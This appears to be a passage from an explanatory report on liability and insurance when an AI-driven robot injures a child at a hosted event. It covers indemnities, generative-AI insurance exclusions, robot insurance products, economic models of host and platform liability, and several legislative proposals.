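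Liability policies usually require prompt notice, and an insurer may refuse a claim reported late. Some policies cover injuries that happen while the policy is running, but others cover only claims made during that time. A host that waits for a lawsuit could therefore lose its cover. It should notify every insurer that might have to pay, including a supplier's insurer if the supplier's policy also protects the host.

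Policies also commonly forbid a company to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The host can still help the family and apologise. In England, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence.

In Britain, whoever controls the premises must report a work-related accident if a member of the public goes straight from the scene to hospital for treatment. EU law requires the manufacturer of a consumer product to report an accident that kills or seriously injures someone, but a robot sold only to businesses may not count as a consumer product. A host with no duty to report can still tell the national product safety authority, which may know of other accidents with the same model.

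When choosing a defendant, the family needs a company that is probably liable, easy to reach and able to pay. Where liability is joint, the family need not sue the company most at fault. In the running case, the family would probably look first at the organiser and the centre for negligence, and at the rental firm in case it imported or modified the robot. The family should also ask every possible distributor to name its supplier. Suing all seven parties would be risky, because in much of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs.

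In some countries, including France and Spain, an injured person can claim directly from the liable company's insurer. This helps if the company is bankrupt or slow to respond, but usually not if the policy excludes the accident.

### How an indemnity works

If the centre owes the family €400,000 and has a full indemnity from the organiser, the centre still has to pay the family, but the organiser must cover the cost. If the organiser has also promised to "defend" the centre, it must pay for the centre's lawyers.

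A host should check who indemnifies whom. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired an excavator and its driver for work at a quarry, and the driver's negligence killed a man. His widow won damages from the plant hire firm. But the standard hire terms made the customer responsible for the driver, and the Court of Appeal let the hire firm recover the damages from the customer. The English ban on excluding liability for negligently causing death did not apply, because the clause left the widow's claim intact and only moved the cost between two businesses. An organiser that hires a robot with an operator on the rental firm's standard terms could likewise be agreeing to indemnify the rental firm.

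The wording also determines which accidents the indemnity covers. The CES 2026 guide for exhibitors at the Fontainebleau, a Las Vegas hotel, contains two versions of the indemnity. One makes exhibitors indemnify the organiser and the hotel against all claims related to their use of the space, including injuries to anyone. The other covers only harm from negligence or intentional misconduct by the exhibitor or its guests. If a robot injured a visitor despite the exhibitor taking every reasonable precaution, the exhibitor might have to cover the whole claim under the wide clause but owe nothing under the narrow one. The wide clause is less certain to cover the organiser's own negligence, because American courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

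An indemnity is worth only what its giver can pay, however broadly it is worded. If the exhibitor goes bankrupt, the organiser must claim alongside the other creditors and may recover only a small fraction of what it is owed. A liability cap can also limit recovery, even when the giver is rich. According to CSIS, the large model suppliers indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims but not against claims for bodily injury, and their contracts typically limit other liability to 12 months' fees. If the rental firm in the running case paid €200 a month for its voice model, such a cap would limit its claim against the supplier to €2,400.

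### Why hosts also require insurance

Exhibitors at the Fontainebleau must carry at least $2 million of general liability insurance, the ordinary business policy for injuries to other people and damage to their property. The policy must name the organiser and the hotel as additional insureds. This means the exhibitor's policy also covers them, and they can normally claim directly from the insurer even if the exhibitor has gone bankrupt.

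Exhibitors must produce a certificate of insurance if the organiser asks for one. The outside contractors they hire, such as stand builders, must provide a certificate before they can enter the venue. The guide adds that exhibitors need proper cover even if nobody asks for proof. The organiser can therefore still complain if an exhibitor turns out to be uninsured, but the exhibitor will have no insurer to pay a claim.

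An insurance certificate usually shows the type and amount of cover and the policy's dates, but often not the exclusions. The guide's insurance requirements do not mention AI, so an exhibitor could present a genuine certificate for a $2 million policy that does not cover its robot. The organiser could argue that this is not the "proper coverage" it asked for. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher warns builders that an AI exclusion can put them in breach of their contracts. But proving a breach would only give the organiser another claim against the exhibitor, and the organiser required insurance in case the exhibitor could not pay.

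### The generative AI exclusions

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for accidents involving it as they would for any others. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general and product liability cover:

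- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, so a policy with this form would still cover a child whom a robot hits.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate type of cover for products and finished work. It matters more to a robot's maker or seller than to a venue.

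Insurers worry that one mistake could cause many claims. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI vision system approves an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. A robot striking one child is a much more familiar kind of loss, but if a manufacturer sent a faulty update to every robot of the same model, many such accidents could happen in a week.

W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Filing with state regulators gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, and CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to use its own. Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests.

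The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 filing records for these exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). One insurer can account for many records because it files separately in different states and for different kinds of policy, so the count does not show how many customers have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), expects that to become clear only as policies come up for renewal. In September, most insurers' wording still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

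### Whether a robot injury is excluded

Whether CG 40 47 applies to an injury depends on what made the robot move. The form applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), a related form with the same definition, defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses".

| Cause of the blow | Would CG 40 47 apply? |
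|---|---|
| The operator pressed the wrong button | Probably not |
| The robot played a recorded dance too close to the audience | Probably not |
| A program that had learned to balance moved the arm | Open to dispute |
| The voice assistant took a shout for a command | Probably |
| The voice assistant told the child to come closer | Probably |

The dispute over the balance program would concern the word "responses". The insurer could argue that an arm movement is the system's response to what its sensors detect. The organiser could reply that the form's examples are text, images, audio, video and code, and that nobody would call a swinging arm content. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and in favour of cover, which would help the organiser. Jones Day advises policyholders, so it has reason to stress this rule, but the rule is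 well established.

The words "arising out of" help the insurer because the AI need not be the only cause. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage warns that the exclusion could apply to a builder who used AI for a single estimate, if that estimate contributed to a later claim. An insurer might argue the same if a programmer used an AI tool to write part of the robot's control software. If courts accepted that argument, the exclusion would apply to many ordinary machines.

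Some insurers' own exclusions are wider. Berkley's exclusion applies to any AI system whose output can influence "physical or virtual environments", which clearly includes a robot. Jones Day says that Berkley wrote it for policies covering directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Those policies don't normally pay for a child's injuries, so a venue would be at greater risk if insurers added similar wording to general liability policies.

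Exclusions also differ in whose use of AI they cover. Berkley's applies to use "by any person or entity", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Others apply only to use "by the insured", according to Dubose and Van Houten's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026). Under the narrower wording, an organiser could argue that only the rental firm was using the AI. That argument is weaker if the organiser chose the robot and directed the show.

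These exclusions give the companies another reason to save the logs. Proof that the operator pressed the wrong button would weaken the rental firm's defence but strengthen its insurance claim, because it would show that the injury had nothing to do with generative AI.

CSIS reports that ISO confirmed in July 2026 it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Depending on their wording, these exclusions could affect a robot that runs agent skills even if it never speaks.

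### New insurance for robots and AI

Insurers now also sell cover for these risks. In November 2026 the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido launched a policy for businesses that use AI robots. It pays for repairs, injury claims, and replacement workers or rented substitutes while a robot is out of service. Premiums are about 20 per cent higher than for conventional industrial cover, according to *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (PYMNTS, 2026). The Chinese insurer CPIC sells cover for humanoids by the day, week or month, which would suit a weekend event. In Britain, a sister company of Tokio Marine & Nichido and the broker Adrian Flux announced what they call the country's first humanoid policy, but it is for households, according to *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

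Other companies insure AI software. Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, planned to cover injuries that result from relying on or interacting with a generative AI system's output, according to Independent Agent. It aimed the policy at businesses that use a vendor's system and did not intend to insure those that adapt a general model into their own product. So the organiser in the running case might qualify, but the rental firm that built the voice assistant might not. CSIS puts the highest limits from two other specialists, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, at $25 million and $50 million per customer. That is far more than one injured child's claim would be worth, so a venue's main difficulty is finding a policy that covers a moving robot.

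### Who pays the €400,000

In the running case, the shopping centre's contracts look complete. The organiser has given the centre an unlimited indemnity and has a €2 million policy that names it as an additional insured. The rental firm has promised to indemnify both the centre and the organiser, but caps its total liability to them at €100,000.

A court finds that the centre's guards watched the children crowd around the robot and did nothing. It holds the centre liable for the full €400,000, and the centre pays the family. According to the logs, the voice assistant processed a shout as a command and started the swing. The organiser's insurer therefore relies on an exclusion like CG 40 47 and pays neither the organiser nor the centre. The organiser pays the centre €150,000 and has nothing left. The rental firm pays its €100,000. The centre bears the remaining €150,000 if its own policy has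 the same exclusion.

| Who bears the cost | Exclusion applies, manufacturer out of reach | No exclusion | Exclusion applies, manufacturer within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser's insurer | €0 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Organiser | €150,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| Rental firm | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Manufacturer | €0 | €0 | €200,000 |
| Shopping centre | €150,000 | €0 | €0 |

Without the exclusion, the organiser's insurer covers the whole €400,000 and then collects €100,000 from the rental firm. The centre and the organiser pay nothing, apart from any excess on the policy.

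If the exclusion stays but the manufacturer has assets in the EU, the result depends on whether the robot was defective. Suppose the court decides that the robot should have stopped when a child came within reach, and puts the manufacturer's share at half. The centre recovers €200,000 from the manufacturer and €100,000 from the rental firm. The organiser has to pay only €100,000, which it can afford.

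In the original version, the organiser still owes the centre €150,000 that it cannot pay. This is a recovery gap, even though every contract is valid and every company has kept its promises as far as it could. The centre bears the loss because it was liable to the family and had the money to pay.

The shortfall could easily have fallen on the child. If the guards had kept the children back as far as they reasonably could, the centre might have owed the family nothing, and the family could have claimed only against the organiser and the rental firm. The rental firm's cap would not bind the family, but a small firm might be able to pay no more than €100,000. The family would then receive €250,000 in total and be €150,000 short. The child is therefore better off if the guards were careless, because the family can then claim against the centre as well.

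The centre could have reduced this risk before the show by refusing the €100,000 cap, asking for a robot policy for the weekend, or reading the organiser's policy instead of its certificate. The easiest precaution would have been to ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covered injuries from a robot with an AI voice assistant. If the insurer had said no, the centre could still have had the assistant switched off.

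## Whether the law should make hosts pay

In the running case, the shopping centre pays partly because it still has money when the other parties have run out. Economists defend making the host pay on the grounds that a developer that cannot pay for an accident has little financial reason to prevent it, so the law may have to give someone else a financial reason to prevent it. But this can seem unfair to a host that did not build the robot, and it could also lead hosts to turn away systems that do more good than harm.

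### When a host makes a good gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can stop someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He had in mind professionals such as accountants and lawyers. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies the idea to internet services and lists Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

- there is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter
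- gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it
- they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go
- the law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

The conditions still help to distinguish between hosts, even though an accident is not always misconduct. Damages will hardly deter a rental firm with one robot and no savings. A shopping centre already has some reason to be careful, because it fears the publicity from a video of an injured child. A skill directory may lose nothing when a skill malfunctions in somebody else's building. If one centre refuses a dangerous robot, the firm can offer it to another, but an app that Apple refuses loses its main route to iPhone users. Any organiser can easily measure a robot's reach, but few can test its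 balance software.

Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch over what they do. An app store is mostly a bouncer, while an organiser who has a floor manager beside the robot for an afternoon is closer to a chaperone during that time.

Gatekeepers also have weaknesses. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017), they depend financially on the clients they monitor, may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and can leave gaps when several work on the same transaction. A trade fair has a conflict of interest because it earns its money from the exhibitors it inspects. An organiser that hires a robot is the paying customer, so it can more easily be strict. But when seven parties are involved with one machine, each may assume that another has checked it.

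### Developers who cannot pay

Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such people tend to take too little care and to engage in risky activities that do more harm than good. They also have less reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear.

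Suppose a robot show has a 1 per cent chance of causing €400,000 of harm, and a check costing €1,000 would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The expected cost is the chance multiplied by the harm, which is the average over many such shows. The developer can pay only €50,000.

| | Expected cost without the check | With the check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm (€400,000) | €4,000 | €800 | €3,200 |
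| Developer's part (€50,000) | €500 | €100 | €400 |
| The rest (€350,000) | €3,500 | €700 | €2,800 |

The check costs €1,000 and prevents €3,200 of harm, so somebody should do it. The developer skips it because doing it would save the developer only €400. A host that is liable for the remaining €2,800 would do the check.

Shavell accordingly lists holding third parties liable among the possible remedies, to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. But a poor host has the same problem as a poor developer. In this example, a host with less than €125,000 would also skip the check, because it would save less than €1,000. The organiser in the running case has €150,000, so it would save €1,200, which makes the check only just worthwhile. If a host has no effective way to check, liability can only make it pay or withdraw.

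### How much of the shortfall a host should bear

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2024) use a mathematical model to work out how much liability a platform should have. The platform deals with safe firms and harmful ones, and cannot tell them apart without an audit. Harmful firms gain more than safe firms from each interaction with users, but the harm they do exceeds that gain. The platform charges firms a fee and can pay for audits that catch some of the harmful ones. In the basic version, lawsuits cost nothing and audits never exclude a safe firm.

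Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary if the firms using the platform can pay for all the harm they do, because the threat of damages keeps the harmful ones away. If the firms cannot pay in full, liability gives the platform a reason to raise its fee or to audit them. Whether a higher fee or auditing works depends on how much the firms can pay.

Some invented numbers that fit the model show why. Suppose one exhibitor in 20 at a fair is harmful. A safe exhibitor gains €1,000 from a show and has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing €400,000 of harm. A harmful one skimps on maintenance, gains €1,800 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing the same harm. Each can pay at most €50,000 in damages, so expected damages are €100 for the safe exhibitor and €500 for the harmful one, leaving them €900 and €1,300. A fee above €900 would drive out the safe exhibitors first, so the organiser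 has to find the harmful ones by auditing.

Excluding a harmful exhibitor is worth €2,200 to society, because it prevents €4,000 of expected harm but forgoes the exhibitor's €1,800 gain. An organiser liable for the whole €350,000 shortfall would save €3,500 in expected damages and lose a €900 fee, so it would gain €2,600 from the exclusion. Because this is more than society gains, the organiser will spend too much on audits. If it were liable for €310,000 instead, its gain would match society's. This is why Hua and Spier conclude that a platform should often bear somewhat less than the full shortfall.

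Now suppose each exhibitor could pay €150,000 in damages. A harmful exhibitor would have only €300 left after expected damages, and a safe one €700. The organiser could charge €700, which would keep out the harmful exhibitors without an audit. It would also earn more than by charging everyone €300, so it would choose the higher fee even if it were not liable.

Hua and Spier argue that courts can observe how much firms are able to pay. But a court would also need to know the exhibitors' profits and accident rates to calculate the €310,000. The model works better as an argument for less than full liability than as a formula for damages.

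The case for liability is weaker where users choose each purchase. If they can see how carefully a store checks its sellers, and they take all the possible harm into account, they will pay less in a careless store, which gives the store enough reason to check without being liable. But liability is easier to justify if buyers underestimate the danger, cannot see the checking, or make purchases that harm other people. Skill stores fit this description well, because even researchers disagree about what some stores check, and the child in the running case did not choose the skill.

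Models of platform liability reach different results. In *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023), sellers decide how much to invest in safety, and they invest less when a platform shares their liability. Compulsory platform liability can then leave consumers better or worse off. A host's liability should therefore add to the developer's rather than replace it, so that a developer with money still has all of it at stake.

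### When the host cancels the show

Suppose the show in the earlier example, with its €1,000 check, earns the host €500 and is worth €3,000 to visitors. Leaving aside the developer's profit, the benefits total €3,500. After subtracting €1,000 for the check and €800 of expected harm, the show is worth €1,700 overall. But the host receives only €500 of the benefits, so if it had to pay for both the check and the harm, it would expect to lose €1,300 and would cancel the show.

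| What happens | Host's result | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Show without a check, host not liable | €500 | –€500 |
| Checked show, host liable for the €350,000 regardless of fault | –€1,200 | €1,700 |
| Checked show, host liable only if it fails to check | –€500 | €1,700 |
| No show | €0 | €0 |

This is a serious objection to host liability, though the first row weakens it. Without liability, the host puts on the unchecked show, which does more harm than good. Cancelling loses a worthwhile event but is still €500 better than running the show unchecked.

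Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, discuss a similar problem with online content. Suppose that hosting some content earns a platform 30, benefits users by 15 and harms others by 40. The content is worth keeping, but a platform that had to pay 40 would remove it. Spier and Van Loo suggest subtracting the users' benefit from the damages, which lowers them to 25. This works when the harm is certain but works badly for rare accidents, because every show benefits its visitors and only one checked show in 500 leads to damages. To credit the host with €3,000 a show, a court would have to subtract €1.5 million from an award of €350,000.

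Higher fees are a more practical answer. If 300 people come to a show worth €10 to the average visitor, each could pay €4 to cover the host's €1,200 loss. The developer might contribute too, since the check saves it €400. Charging visitors is easy for a museum that sells tickets and harder for a shopping centre that lets people in free. A free model library has no fee to raise. Lefouili and Madio note in *The economics of platform liability* (2022) that stricter liability can affect a platform's terms and business model as well as its prices, so such a library might start to charge or accept only established companies.

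Insurance helps a small host in a different way, by turning a possible €350,000 loss into a predictable bill, but it does not remove the average cost. Even if the insurer made no profit, the premium for a checked show would be €700, and the host would still lose €1,200. An insurer that can tell whether a show was checked can charge €3,500 for an unchecked one, which gives the host the same reason to check as before. If the insurer cannot tell and charges everyone the same premium, a fully insured host can save €1,000 by skipping the check.

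The law could instead make the host liable only if it fails to check. Its loss on a checked show would then fall to €500, or less than €2 a visitor. Shavell says this rule works better on parties with little money, because taking care frees them from liability altogether. In the example, a host with €110,000 would check under this rule, because checking saves it €1,100, but not under strict liability, where checking saves it only €880.

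Spier and Van Loo think a fault-based rule could give adequate incentives in typical cases where reasonable care prevents the harm. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care, but there would probably be many more lawsuits. That matters because, in the American studies they cite, injured people received only 40 to 57 cents of every dollar defendants paid.

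A fault rule has two drawbacks. A host that has checked ignores the remaining €800 of expected harm, so it can go ahead with shows that are not worth holding. And if a child is hurt at a properly checked show, the host owes the family nothing. If the developer can pay only €50,000, the family is €350,000 short.

### Five proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, favours dividing liability according to who controls a system and knows about its risks. Reed and colleagues propose something similar for regulation, though not for damages. They would consider each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, and would leave the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft funded their research and sells AI to such businesses, so it has an interest in who bears primary responsibility.

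Others would place liability mainly on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026). The case for this is strongest when one test can serve many hosts. A developer that would skip a €1,000 check before a single show has good reason to pay for a €1,000 software test that covers 500 shows. But a developer's test cannot establish where a museum will put its barrier.

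Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Some businesses that use these systems, which the bill calls deployers, would also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would make them easier to sue but not necessarily easier to collect from. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January, when Durbin retires.

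In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. It defined operators to include anyone who had some control over the risk and benefited from the system, which could have covered an event organiser. The European Commission's own proposal two years later did not include strict liability or compulsory insurance.

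*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that lets in only companies with enough money of their own. An asset rule shuts out some poor companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. Insurance lets them in if they can afford the premium. If the developer in the example had to buy €400,000 of cover from an insurer that could see whether it checked, checking would cut its premium by €3,200, the same amount as the harm it prevents. If the insurer could not see this, compulsory insurance could make the developer less careful, and the asset rule might work better.

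Supporters of immunity for neutral hosts fear that any of these rules would make hosts too cautious. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argues that the threat of liability, or of having to act as gatekeepers, makes services less willing to host other people's material. A related fear is that liability holds back innovation. The evidence Spier and Van Loo review is mixed. In one study of manufacturers, research spending rose with liability risk when that risk was low or moderate, but fell when it was high. In another, limits on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer new patents for medical devices.

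A small museum with a hired robot guide and a large app store would fare very differently under these proposals:

| Proposal | Small museum | Large app store |
|---|---|---|
| Liability by control and knowledge | Pays for a missing barrier or an ignored complaint, but not for a hidden software fault | Pays for dangerous apps it promoted or had warnings about, after a dispute over what it knew |
| Liability on developers | Pays nothing for the robot's own faults; an injured visitor depends on the developer's money | Has little new reason to screen developers who cannot pay |
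| Liability on developers and some deployers (AI LEAD Act) | Pays under the bill if it alters the robot substantially or misuses it on purpose | Probably pays nothing under the bill for an app it only lists |
| Compulsory insurance | Gets a predictable bill, but may have to cancel if no insurer will cover one weekend at a reasonable price | Can easily afford cover; if it demands proof of insurance from developers, it may lose the hobbyists |
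| Immunity for neutral hosts | Gains nothing from today's online rules; a new immunity for venues would weaken its reason to keep children back | Keeps a wide choice of apps, but people hurt by untraceable developers may get nothing |

In the museum case, basing liability on control and knowledge works best. The museum can put up a barrier and train its staff, but it should not have to guarantee software it cannot inspect. The drawback is that the family must pay to find out what each party controlled and knew. The museum may also be too small to get answers from its supplier. Hopkins and colleagues argue that a company's power within the supply chain affects how it can respond to a harm, and a museum that rents one robot has very little power.

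A large app store has a weaker claim to the same leniency. It earns a commission on many apps, can spread the cost of an accident over millions of sales, and decides which developers to admit. There is a good case for making it cover at least part of what an insolvent or untraceable developer owes for a physical injury, even if its own checks were reasonable. Extending that rule to a free skill directory would be a mistake. The directory loses no income when it deletes a harmless skill, so liability would push it to delete almost anything its scanners flag.

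China's supplementary liability is a compromise. At the 30 per cent share used earlier, a careless host would risk paying €120,000, so the €1,000 check would save it €1,200 on average.

In the running case, if only developers were liable, the family could claim only against a manufacturer outside the EU and the author of a skill. A rule based on control and knowledge would make the organiser liable for the missing distance, the centre for its guards and the rental firm for the skill, but each might owe only its own share unless the law also made them jointly liable. Compulsory insurance would compensate the family despite the organiser's lack of money, as long as the law did not let the insurer exclude generative AI.
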